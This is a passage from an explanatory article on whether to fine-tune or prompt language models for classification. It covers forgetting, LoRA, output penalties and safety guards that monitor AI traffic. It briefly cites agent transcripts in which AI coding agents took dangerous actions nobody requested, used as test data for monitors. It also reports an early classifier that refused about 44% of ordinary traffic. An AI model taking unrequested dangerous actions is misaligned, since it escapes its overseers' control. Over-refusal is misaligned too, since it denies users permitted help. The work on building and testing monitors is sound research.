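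Other tests gave smaller differences. In one, the model had to conclude from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp, and prompting did noticeably better than fine-tuning. In another, it had to conclude from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance on these syllogisms, perhaps because simple word associations are enough for some of them, but prompting did much better.

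Fine-tuning worked best when the facts belonged to a larger structure. Lampinen and colleagues built one with 110 real-world categories of animals and objects, renamed with nonsense words. The fine-tuned model could sometimes reverse a statement about these categories. To use real names, a model that has learned that birds include eagles may also have learned that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer that eagles are birds. Prompting still worked better, though adding the model's own inferences to the training data could close the gap. When the training data gave only one fact about a category, models had difficulty inferring the rest with either method.

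These experiments used one model and mostly nonsense words, and storing facts is a different task from sorting texts. Together with the grammar results, though, they suggest that fine-tuning is good at fitting a regular pattern from many examples, such as annotators' habits. Prompting seems better when the model has to combine what it is told with something else, as when it applies a definition of loyalty to a text about a lighthouse keeper.

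### Conditions that favour each method

The conditions below can conflict. Having a thousand labelled tweets is a reason to fine-tune a model for next month's tweets, but not for short stories. The label counts are rough because they come from tests on familiar kinds of text and rise as prompted models improve.

| Condition | Favours fine-tuning | Favours prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | More than about 100 for tasks with several categories, and several hundred to several thousand for two-way tasks | Fewer than about 30, or too few to include the main kinds of case |
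| Clarity of the definition | The right label depends on coders' habits that nobody has written down, or the category is residual, like "Unknown" | The ordinary meaning of the category is the one wanted, or the rules for difficult cases fit in the prompt |
| Distance of the shift | New texts come from the same source, with the same labelling rules | New texts come from other sources or follow other labelling rules, or the categories change |
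| Size of the model | The model is small, or does the task poorly from a prompt | The model is large and already does the task well from a prompt |

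## Ways to learn from labels and keep the pretrained concept

A team with 300 labelled tweets may want a model that follows its annotators' conventions and still recognises betrayal in a short story. Some methods for achieving both restrict how training can change the model's features, weights or outputs, while others change the training examples. The choice depends partly on how much of the training process the team can control, because commercial fine-tuning services let customers choose the data but not change the loss function.

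### Training a classifier on frozen features

The most cautious method leaves the model unchanged and uses a linear probe as the classifier. Buckmann and Hill (2025) did this with Llama-2-7B in *Improving text classification*, a Bank of England working paper. They put each sentence into a prompt that states the task and stops just before the answer. They then fitted the probe to the 4,096 features $e$ from the last layer, with a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ in the loss to keep the probe's weights $w$ small. This helps when there are thousands of weights and only a few dozen sentences.

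They tested it on 17 tasks with two to four categories, such as spotting clickbait or irony. With 100 labels, the classifier was more accurate on average than a prompted GPT-4, and in most tasks it overtook GPT-4 with 60 to 75 labels per category. In four tasks it never matched GPT-4. One of these was a central-banking task whose annotators had followed a detailed guide. The classifier reached 63% on it with 400 labels, compared with 67% for GPT-4. The method can run on a computer with 16 GB of memory and no graphics processor. But the experiments date from 2023, GPT-4 is no longer a strong benchmark, and the test sentences came from the same datasets as the training sentences.

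*In-Context Probing* (Amini and Ciaramita, 2023) found that, with older FLAN-T5 models, a similar classifier became competitive with in-context learning at about 40 labels. The classifier was also much less sensitive to how the instruction was worded. On a task about climate claims, small changes in wording brought in-context learning close to chance but hardly affected the classifier.

The prompted model's own answer is also a linear function of these features. If $e_1$ and $e_0$ are the output weights for the two labels, the logit gap is $(e_1 - e_0)\cdot e$. Fitting a new classifier replaces this pretrained direction with one learned from the labels. A more conservative option keeps the direction and learns only two numbers, $c$ and $d$:

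$$z_{\text{new}} = c\,(z_1 - z_0) + d$$

As long as $c$ is positive, the texts stay in the same order, so AUC can't fall on any source. This can teach the model how generous the annotators are, but nothing else about their conventions. Buckmann and Hill also fitted classifiers to the model's logits, which did worse than classifiers fitted to the features.

Freezing the features doesn't stop the new classifier from learning a shortcut. If every tweet about loyalty in the labelled set is patriotic, the classifier can learn to detect patriotism instead. But freezing leaves the starting model unchanged, so a single pass through it can give both the prompted score and the classifier's score for each text. A team can then have someone read the texts where the two scores disagree.

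### Keeping the weights close to the start

LoRA limits how the weights can change, and the width of its thin matrices, called the rank, sets how tight the limit is. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. After training on programming exercises, the model solved 36% of test problems at rank 16, 42% at rank 64 and 50% at rank 256, which matched full fine-tuning. Its average on three older tests of common sense and science was 0.51 at rank 64 and 0.41 after full fine-tuning. In mathematics, full fine-tuning gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting, and LoRA at rank 256 forgot nearly as much.

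Later results disagree about whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on several tasks in turn, and accuracy on the earlier ones fell by 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. Yet the final average was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA. Since LoRA lost almost nothing, it must have learned the tasks less well to begin with, by something like 20 points.

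Studies that compare LoRA and full fine-tuning at equal levels of learning also conflict. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model learned almost the same number of new medical answers with LoRA (193) as with full fine-tuning (191). After LoRA, it failed on 50% of the questions it used to answer correctly, compared with 47% after full fine-tuning. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also reports similar forgetting for both methods. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports less forgetting with LoRA at equal fit, except at high learning rates, where LoRA could forget more. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) describes a case in which LoRA both learned less and forgot more. LoRA is still worth trying because it uses fewer computing resources, but its effect on other text has to be measured each time.

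Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared six lightweight fine-tuning methods, tuning the learning rate for each and averaging over three training runs. Plain LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. They also split each weight matrix into components by size and reset some components to their original values after training. Resetting the largest components reduced forgetting most for all six methods.

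A penalty can hold the weights near the start more directly. The simplest adds the squared distance from the starting weights $\theta_0$ to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$$

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) refines this by penalising changes more heavily when they are likely to harm earlier abilities. This preserved about 4 points of accuracy that plain LoRA lost.

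Weights are only a rough guide to behaviour, however, since two networks with quite different weights can compute nearly the same thing. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore proposed LDIFS, which penalises the distance between features:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Phi_\theta(x_i) - \Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

Here $\Phi$ joins features from several layers into one list, and the $x_i$ are the training images. For CLIP, the averages over their ten fine-tuning tasks are as follows, in percentage points:

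| Method | Accuracy on the new task | Change in probe accuracy on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.9 | −4.4 |
| Output layer first, no penalty | 91.6 | −2.6 |
| Penalty on weights | 90.8 | −1.6 |
| Output layer first, penalty on weights | 90.7 | +0.3 |
| LDIFS | 92.0 | +0.5 |
| Output layer first, LDIFS | 91.7 | +0.9 |

Penalising the weights lowered performance on the new task by about a point, while LDIFS barely lowered it and eliminated the average drop on other tasks. LDIFS applied its penalty only to the training images, but features for other datasets also stayed close to the originals. It requires a second copy of the model to process every training image. All these results are for image models.

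Weight averaging needs no change to the training at all. After fine-tuning has moved the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, it mixes the two:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Suppose the loss on stories is lowest at $\theta_0$, the loss on tweets is lowest at $\theta_1$, and each rises with the square of the distance from its lowest point along the line between them. The mixture then has $\alpha^2$ of the harm to stories and $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the gain on tweets. At $\alpha = 1/2$, that is a quarter of the harm and three quarters of the gain. Real losses may not have this shape, so finding the best $\alpha$ requires testing several values, which takes no further training. When Ye and colleagues applied a cruder mixture to Llama-3-8B, resetting a fifth of its weights to their starting values, its answers to new factual questions improved.

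### Keeping the outputs close to the start

Preserving features doesn't guarantee that the answers stay the same. In the earlier example with the generous annotators, training only the output weight left the features untouched and still did the most harm to the story's score. A penalty on the outputs guards the answers themselves. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the starting model's probabilities $\pi_0$ and the new ones $\pi$:

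$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. Adding $\beta$ times this quantity to the cross-entropy loss on a labelled text has the same effect as replacing the label $y$ with

$$\frac{y + \beta\,\pi_0(1 \mid x)}{1+\beta}$$

If the annotators label "Happy Fourth of July!" 1 for loyalty and the starting model gives it 0.1, then $\beta = 1$ makes the target 0.55. The penalty moves the target for each training text to a value between the annotators' label and the starting model's score. Unlabelled stories have only the starting model's score as a target, so the penalty preserves that score.

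Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty of this kind. The model writes its own answers, a reward marks the right ones, and training makes those more likely. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared this with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on answers written by a larger model. They measured the gain on the task and the average drop on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests, in percentage points:

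| Model | Task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
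| | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The main reason was that the training answers came from the model's current version, which researchers call on-policy training. Removing the penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting, but it caused little or none when Chen, Razin and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This method matched the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning and takes considerably less computation than generating answers at every step.

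*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation. When a task has many right answers, on-policy training tends towards those the model already favours, while a supervised label may be a right answer the model would rarely give. The paper illustrates this with a task in which any even digit is a correct response to a picture of an even digit. Suppose a model shown such a picture puts 0.8 of its probability on even digits, including 0.1 on "2". The nearest fully correct distribution drops the odd digits and rescales the rest, and its divergence from the original is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If the label is always "2", fitting it exactly gives a divergence of −ln 0.1, or 2.3.

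In that experiment, divergence from the starting model on the new task predicted forgetting almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.96$), though it did so less well in language models ($R^2 = 0.71$). Supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels nearest to the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage came from the answers rather than the algorithm. Chen, Razin and colleagues agree that on-policy data reduces forgetting, but found that divergence did not always predict forgetting in their experiments.

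This may not do much to help a classifier that outputs a 1 or a 0. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed a simple model in which each answer can be phrased in several ways. Their supervised labels were always correct but favoured certain phrasings. If the labels always express yes as "Yes" but spread no over "No", "no" and "Not", training raises the top yes token more than any single no token, which can change old answers from no to yes. They proved that, under some further conditions, supervised training introduces errors on a task that the model had mastered, while reinforcement learning introduces none. This cause of errors disappears when the labels don't favour any phrasing, as is the case when a label can only be 1 or 0.

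The same analysis reveals a different effect that does apply to digits. If the model gives the correct answer a probability $P$, then

$$\text{step}_{\text{reinforcement}} = P \times \text{step}_{\text{supervised}}$$

where each step is the change in how the model separates the two meanings. For "Happy Fourth of July!", with $P = 0.1$, reinforcement learning moves the model a tenth as far as supervised training does. It therefore learns slowly from labels that contradict a confident model. That protects a concept from careless annotators, but it also makes the annotators' conventions harder to learn, and those are often the reason for fine-tuning.

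A team that relies on a commercial service can approximate a penalty on outputs by adding to the training data. Before fine-tuning, it can have the starting model label a few hundred stories, maxims and news items, then mix these into the training set. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports a similar method, in which a model trains on a new task and on its own answers to earlier tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average drop in score on earlier tasks shrank from 13.9 points to 2.3 with a 1% budget for these answers, and to 0.7 with a 10% budget. The study covers whole tasks, not one concept across kinds of text, and the method also preserves the starting model's mistakes.

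### Changing the examples

Mixing in general text is simpler but seems to help less. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, replacing the pure medical training data with a mixture that was half web text improved results on unrelated tests by about half a point, and cost about 6 points on one of the medical tests. Random web pages may exercise few of the abilities that training is putting at risk. (Developers of safety classifiers have also tried instruction data after the classifier training.)

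Choosing harder training examples may not help, because hard examples are often mislabelled. Stacey and colleagues tested this on inference between sentences, replacing up to 1,500 of the 10,000 training pairs with pairs that a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had got wrong, and found no improvement. When they checked 50 of these pairs by hand, they disagreed with 54% of the labels, compared with 4% in the original data. Of the pairs on which the model was only uncertain, 24% had doubtful labels, and using these pairs gave slightly better results.

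They had more success with pairs that the prompted model wrote itself, across a range of subjects. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the six challenging sets and the five others:

| Training data | GPT-4o-mini, challenging | GPT-4o-mini, others | Gemini 2.0 Flash, challenging | Gemini 2.0 Flash, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted) | 64.8 | 83.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| SNLI only | 59.6 | 79.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
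| With short, simple pairs | 58.8 | 83.3 | 64.4 | 83.6 |
| With long, complex pairs | 60.9 | 82.2 | 68.7 | 83.5 |

The short pairs brought GPT-4o-mini back to its prompted level on the easier sets but did not help on the challenging ones. Long pairs, in which the answer depends on several parts of a four-sentence passage, helped on both kinds of set, but both models still scored well below their prompted level on the challenging sets. The researchers had the model label each long pair eight times and kept only those with eight identical answers, which added 2.3 points on the challenging sets. New pairs about the subjects in a given test set helped no more than pairs about other subjects.

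Lampinen and colleagues used the starting model to write out inferences from the training data. In one version, they prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also yielded "zax are shorter than trillips". In the other, they put the whole training set into the prompt and asked for everything that followed from combining one document with the rest. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences raised accuracy on the reversed celebrity descriptions from near zero to nearly perfect. On the larger structure of renamed animals and objects, this method often worked better than giving the model all the documents in its prompt. It helped little with categories when the data contained only one fact about them.

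Those experiments concern facts, but the idea also applies to labels. A team could ask the starting model to rewrite each labelled tweet as a story, a maxim and a headline, keeping whatever makes it a case of betrayal. This would break the link between the label and the style of a tweet. It would not correct the annotators' habits, because each new text would keep the label they gave the original tweet. Someone would also have to check that the rewriting had not changed the correct label.

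### Testing with 300 labels

Buckmann and Hill noticed that showing one classifier is better than another takes far more labels than training one. With 300 labels, test design therefore matters at least as much as the choice of method. Suppose the labels cover 100 tweets, 100 news sentences and 100 Reddit comments.

1. Keep the prompted starting model as a baseline. Spend some effort on its prompt, including one version with the labelled examples in it, and test it on exactly the same texts as every trained model. Without this baseline, a drop on new text could just mean that the new text is harder.

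2. Hold out a whole source. Train on the tweets and news, test on the Reddit comments, then rotate until each source has served as the test. Choose the threshold, the learning rate and the number of passes without looking at the held-out source. If all 300 labels come from tweets, labelling 100 texts from somewhere else is a better use of time than labelling 100 more tweets.

3. Report each category separately, with its uncertainty. If 22 of 100 held-out texts involve loyalty and the model finds 80% of them, the standard error of that recall is about 9 points. For an AUC of 0.85 it is about 0.05, so a difference of 0.03 between two models would mean little.

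4. Compare the models text by text. Only the texts on which exactly one model is right can separate them. If the prompted model alone is right on 12 of 100 texts and the fine-tuned one alone on 4, the gap in accuracy is 8 points, yet a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The same proportions over all three rotations would be 36 against 12, which chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries.

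5. Repeat the training with different random seeds and different samples of the training texts. Stacey and colleagues' gain from uncertain examples was not statistically significant with five seeds, but was with 20. Such repetition is rare. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on lightweight fine-tuning methods and found only nine that documented repeated training of both the new method and its main rival, with the resulting uncertainty.

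Ten repetitions for each of three held-out sources would cost about $19 at the price of the 300-example run in the moral-classification experiment. More runs reduce the noise from training but not the noise from having only 100 test texts per source, and three sources are still a small sample of the kinds of text a classifier may be used on. If the two models perform equally well on the held-out sources, the prompted one is the safer choice for unfamiliar text, since a new category or rule requires only a new prompt. The fine-tuned model may still be better for next month's tweets, and a separate test on held-back tweets can check this.

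## Classifiers that detect harmful content

Chatbot developers and online platforms use safety classifiers, often called guards, to decide which messages to block or send for review. The categories include hate speech, self-harm and help with cyberattacks. A capable general model recognises most of these if asked, so developers face much the same choice as the team with 300 tweets. They use three designs:

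- Prompted model: a general model reads a written policy along with each message. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a system with one policy document per category. The document for harassment runs to over 300 lines, and the model reads all of it for every conversation.
- Single-task classifier: developers train a model on messages labelled under one policy, and any prompt stays the same throughout. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, a traditional classifier never sees the policy and has to infer it from the labels.
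- Multi-task classifier: every training example includes a policy or question in the prompt, and these differ from task to task. The aim is a model that applies whatever policy it finds in its prompt. Meta's LlamaGuard is an early example.

### Rare harms, changing policies and few false alarms

Suppose that in 100 of a million conversations the user seeks help with a serious crime, and a classifier catches 90 of them. If its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless conversations that it flags) is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations. At a rate of 0.1%, it flags about 1,000 harmless ones, and still only about one flag in 12 is correct. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore set thresholds at which its classifiers refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The final system flagged 0.05% of the real traffic to Anthropic's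 models.

When a classifier's false-alarm rate is very low, unfamiliar text can account for most of its errors. If 1% of harmless conversations are of a kind missing from the training data, and the classifier wrongly flags a tenth of them, they alone produce a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

AUC can hide this problem because it averages over all false-alarm rates, including ones that no developer would accept. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, also use a version that covers only rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale:

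$$\text{logAUC} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-3}^{-1} R(10^u)\,du$$

Here $R(f)$ is the recall at false-alarm rate $f$. A classifier that catches nothing until its false-alarm rate reaches 5%, and everything from there on, has an AUC of 0.95 but a logAUC of only 0.15. (Guessing gives about 0.02.)

Rarity also means that developers have few real examples of the worst requests to train on. Policies change as well, and a single-task classifier needs retraining each time. The setting matters too, since a privacy violation in a hiring process looks very different from one on social media. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on examples generated from over 150 real policies in eight domains. The table gives F1, in per cent, for three of them:

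| Guard | Messaging | EU privacy law | Finance | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 4 | 62.1 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| LLM Guard, running on GPT-4o | 76.8 | 74.5 | 85.9 | 62.9 | 49.0 | 83.9 |

If half of the examples are unsafe, as generating them in pairs suggests, a guard that flags everything scores 67%. LlamaGuard 4 scored far lower on privacy law, possibly because breaches of that law fall outside the categories Meta trained it on. If so, the low score reflects a difference in policy more than a failure to understand privacy. Granite Guardian, a small trained model from IBM, beat the guard running on GPT-4o in nine of the twelve settings that Kang and colleagues report, and lost in the three that involve social media. So training does not always make a guard narrower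 than a prompted model.

### Training on one task and testing on another

Martin and Roger tested open Qwen3 models before and after LoRA training, which shows what training did to a particular model, as none of those comparisons does. The models answered 1 or 0, and the scoring was the same as in Chen and colleagues' moral-classification experiment.

One training set consisted of generated conversations in which a user either does or doesn't seek help causing cyber harm. The main test used transcripts of AI agents doing coding tasks. In some, the agent also took a dangerous action that nobody had requested. Training on the cyber conversations alone produced 75% of the improvement gained by training on agent transcripts. When Martin and Roger combined the two sets, results were still improving at 14 cyber conversations per transcript, so plentiful data from a related task can make up for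 a shortage of data from the target task.

Paraphrasing the question or asking for "yes" and "no" instead of digits did not affect the models' performance, so they had not just learned to respond to one wording. The training also carried over to answers with reasoning, although the training examples contained none. After single-digit training on cyber harm, Qwen3-8B's AUC when it reasoned before answering rose from 0.84 to 0.94.

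But the training also caused two failures. A model trained to detect cyber harm began to flag requests involving chemical harm and misinformation, even though its prompt covered only cyberattacks. Martin and Roger call this "overflowing". They also found "sticking", in which a trained model keeps applying the old rule after the prompt has changed. When the question was changed to "Is the user French?" for conversations like those in the training data, the model still answered yes to the harmful ones, though it had answered this question correctly before training.

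Both failures are forms of shortcut learning, and the way the data was made helps to explain them. The harmless conversations were about subjects such as defending a network or studying security. The recipe for generating them didn't call for conversations that were harmful in some other way, so the labels fit "harmful" as well as they fit "harmful to computer systems". The question was the same every time, so the model didn't need to read it. Mixing cyber conversations with agent transcripts doesn't fully solve this, because each kind of text comes with its own question, and the model can still tell from the text alone which rule to apply. Asking different questions about the same conversations would remove that cue.

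Martin and Roger largely corrected both failures by training the model on general instructions afterwards, which slightly reduced its performance on the original task. General instructions are unlikely to have taught the model from scratch to recognise a French user, so it probably kept that ability throughout, and the earlier training only made it harder to access.

The order of training matters because each classification example contributes a single token to the loss. One experiment used 3,000 such examples and 200,000 instructions with responses averaging about 4,000 tokens, or one classification token for roughly every 270,000 others. Shuffling everything together diluted the classification training. Training on classification first kept most of its benefit, as did multiplying the classification loss by 125. The starting model wrote the responses to the instructions, so the second stage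 did not also teach it a new style.

The cyber-harm training used about 42,000 labelled conversations, so overflowing and sticking aren't confined to small labelled sets. They depend on which distinctions the examples contain. Scores on two general benchmarks barely changed after this training, at 0.854 and 0.856 for following instructions and 0.595 and 0.596 for academic knowledge. These benchmarks evidently don't detect sticking, because their questions look nothing like the training conversations. A useful check has to combine a new question with text familiar from training.

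### Five policies for the same images

Platforms revise what they allow. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests how harm classifiers handle such changes, using pairs of images. One image in each pair is unsafe, and the other is an edited copy without the offending part, for example with a camera in place of a weapon. Annotators labelled every image under five policies. L1 permits everything, while under L5, which prohibits even a kiss, 59% of the images are unsafe.

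The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. They used either supervised training or reinforcement learning. The scores are F1 in per cent, except for L1, where the measure is accuracy because no image is unsafe:

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted) | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
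| Supervised, L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised, L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Supervised, L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement, L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Reinforcement, L4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| Reinforcement, L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

The row of zeros occurs because every image in the L1 training data had the label "safe", so the model learned to answer "safe" to everything. It therefore finds no unsafe images, and its F1 is zero under any other policy, although it would still label 41% of the images correctly under L5. This is an extreme case of training labels that a model can predict without using the policy.

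The other supervised rows are better evidence about ordinary policy changes. Training on L4 made the model more lenient and lowered its L5 score by 12 points. Training on L5 raised the L5 score by 14 points and changed the other scores by −7 to +4 points. Piao and colleagues call this a severe drop on the permissive policies, but the L1 accuracy has a standard error of nearly 5 points because there are only about 120 test images.

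Reinforcement learning left most scores close to where they started, partly because it taught the model little. After training on L1, where "safe" is always the right answer, the model was right only half the time. On L5 it gained less than 3 points. As with LoRA, the model may have forgotten less only because it learned less.

On a larger training set the comparison is more favourable to reinforcement learning. QwenGuard-7B, an earlier guard from another team, learned from a set of labelled images by supervised training, and Piao and colleagues used the same data for reinforcement learning:

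| Model | Test matching the training data | UnsafeBench | Five policies | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | 57.1 | 41.7 | 48.7 | 56.9 |
| QwenGuard-7B (supervised) | 84.6 | 43.6 | 32.8 | 36.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.8 | 62.4 | 45.6 | 57.0 |

On UnsafeBench, an independent set of harmful and harmless images, reinforcement learning improved on the prompted model by 21 points, while QwenGuard barely improved. Neither form of training raised the average score across the five policies, so a model can learn to recognise more kinds of harm without getting better at following a new rule about them.

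QwenGuard scored low on general tasks, whereas Martin and Roger's benchmark scores did not change. When asked how many cars were approaching in a picture, QwenGuard gave a safety assessment instead of choosing one of the answers. Some of its drop in score therefore probably comes from answering in its training format rather than from losing vision or knowledge. Differences between the two teams' training methods may also have contributed.

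### Training on many datasets

Overflowing and sticking should become less common if the training data forces a model to attend to the prompt. *From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) combines 36 English datasets on hate speech and related problems, with about 650,000 examples and 61 tasks. It keeps each dataset's own labels and turns each task into a question. The same model might have to determine whether one text is hateful, identify which group another insults, and reply to a third.

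They trained Qwen3-4B on everything and tested it on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. To see how it would do on an unfamiliar dataset, they also trained nine further models, leaving out the training data of one test dataset each time. The table compares these with the prompted starting model on some of the tasks. Nearly all the scores are F1, in per cent:

| Task | Prompted | Test dataset left out of training | Trained on all datasets |
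|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny (AMI18) | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| Several kinds of toxicity (Jigsaw) | 59.2 | 70.1 | 80.7 |
| Hate speech (HatEval19) | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| Targeted or not (HatEval19) | 33.3 | 29.3 | 80.0 |
| Targeted or not (HASOC19) | 63.4 | 44.0 | 52.8 |
| Targeted or not (OffensEval20) | 72.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |

Training on the other datasets raised the average score by 6 points and improved results on 11 of the 17 tasks, which is the opposite of narrowing. Adding the test dataset's own training examples raised the average by another 14 points, which suggests that performance depends heavily on the conventions of each dataset's annotators.

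The fine-tuned model did worse than the prompted model on six tasks when each task's dataset was left out of training. Half of these tasks involve deciding whether a text has a specific target. Edman and colleagues suggest that the datasets for these tasks differ in their annotation rules or collection methods, since targeted texts make up 51% of one training set and 85% and 88% of the other two. A base-rate bias toward common labels may also contribute. On three tasks, the prompted model still did better than the fine-tuned model trained on all the data.

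GPT-5 mini, prompted in the same study, averaged 55.3, about the same as the much smaller trained model on the held-out datasets. Its prompts named categories without defining them, which made it a weaker baseline than it could have been. Many of the datasets consist of tweets, so holding one out is more likely to change the annotators than the kind of text.

After training on all the English data, the model was worse at classifying hate speech in other languages than it had been when prompted. It missed much of the hate speech, especially slurs, but still classified harmless text almost perfectly. The decline was largest in Arabic and Hindi. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset classified about as well as the prompted model, and generally did better on a set of tests for particular kinds of hate speech. In this case, the extra labels made the narrowing worse because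 they were all in English.

A small set can even broaden a guard if its examples vary in the right way. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats, such as a single request, a long conversation and a log of an agent's actions. They trained a 600-million-parameter guard on these versions, using a loss that also encourages similar features for different versions of the same case. F1 rose by an average of 45 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, and fell by less than half a point on tests of ordinary prompts and responses. The starting guard had a lot of room to improve, since F1 rose by over 60 points on one of the three benchmarks.

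### Generating examples from a written policy

Collecting many existing datasets works for hate speech, but there aren't dozens of labelled datasets of requests for help with chemical weapons. Developers can instead have a language model write the examples from a policy, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The constitution lists restricted kinds of content, such as "acquiring restricted chemicals", and permitted kinds, such as "explaining high-school chemistry".

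A model that has not learned to refuse harmful requests writes queries for every category on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples to produce more, and add harmless text from other sources. The classifier still learns from labelled examples, but these cover a much wider range of content than a sample of real traffic would. A subtype that occurs once in a million real conversations can have hundreds of examples in the training set.

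Martin and Roger's cyber-harm data came from a similar process on a smaller scale. They combined 10 invented users with 200 scenarios and asked a model for 15 harmful and 15 harmless conversations per combination, or 60,000 in all. The model produced 53,333. Claude Opus 4.5 then checked these against the policy, and 46,623 remained after filtering. Martin and Roger asked for clear-cut cases, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves few examples near the policy's boundary.

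*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard built to cover that boundary. Its constitution has 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless examples with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose, such as journalism or defence against an attack, so that a word like "malware" no longer predicts the label. They also generated both harmful and harmless examples in 46 languages, so that the language of a message doesn't predict the label either.

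The smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter version of HaloGuard averaged an F1 of 90.9% on seven benchmarks, better than guards with up to 27 billion parameters. It differs from those guards in many ways besides its matched pairs, so the scores don't show how much the pairs helped. Its average false-alarm rate was 4.3%, or 43,000 per million harmless messages. The rate in use should be lower, because ordinary traffic contains fewer borderline cases than these benchmarks, but the benchmarks can't show whether it would come near 0.1%.

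Unless instructed otherwise, a language model generating training data tends to write clean, uniform prompts unlike those of real users, which is why HaloGuard's developers imitated the style of real messages. The labels also depend on how the generating model interprets the policy, so the classifier will learn any misinterpretations. However many examples the data contains, it will lack any kind of harm that the policy's writers didn't anticipate.

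Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers trained this way, which used Claude 3.5 Haiku, with prompted classifiers, which used the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts included no examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or included 32 examples from the training data. The trained classifiers stopped more harmful exchanges, cost less to run, and added fewer refusals on ordinary traffic. They raised the refusal rate there by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Harmless questions about chemistry triggered more refusals, as one might expect given how close they are to harmful ones. An earlier version of the system, with stricter thresholds and a shorter list of permitted content, had refused about 44% of all traffic.

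### Reading the policy at run time

A classifier trained on generated data still needs new data and retraining when the policy changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, avoids this by taking the developer's policy as input along with the message. The model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. A gaming forum could write a rule about discussions of cheating and use it the same day.

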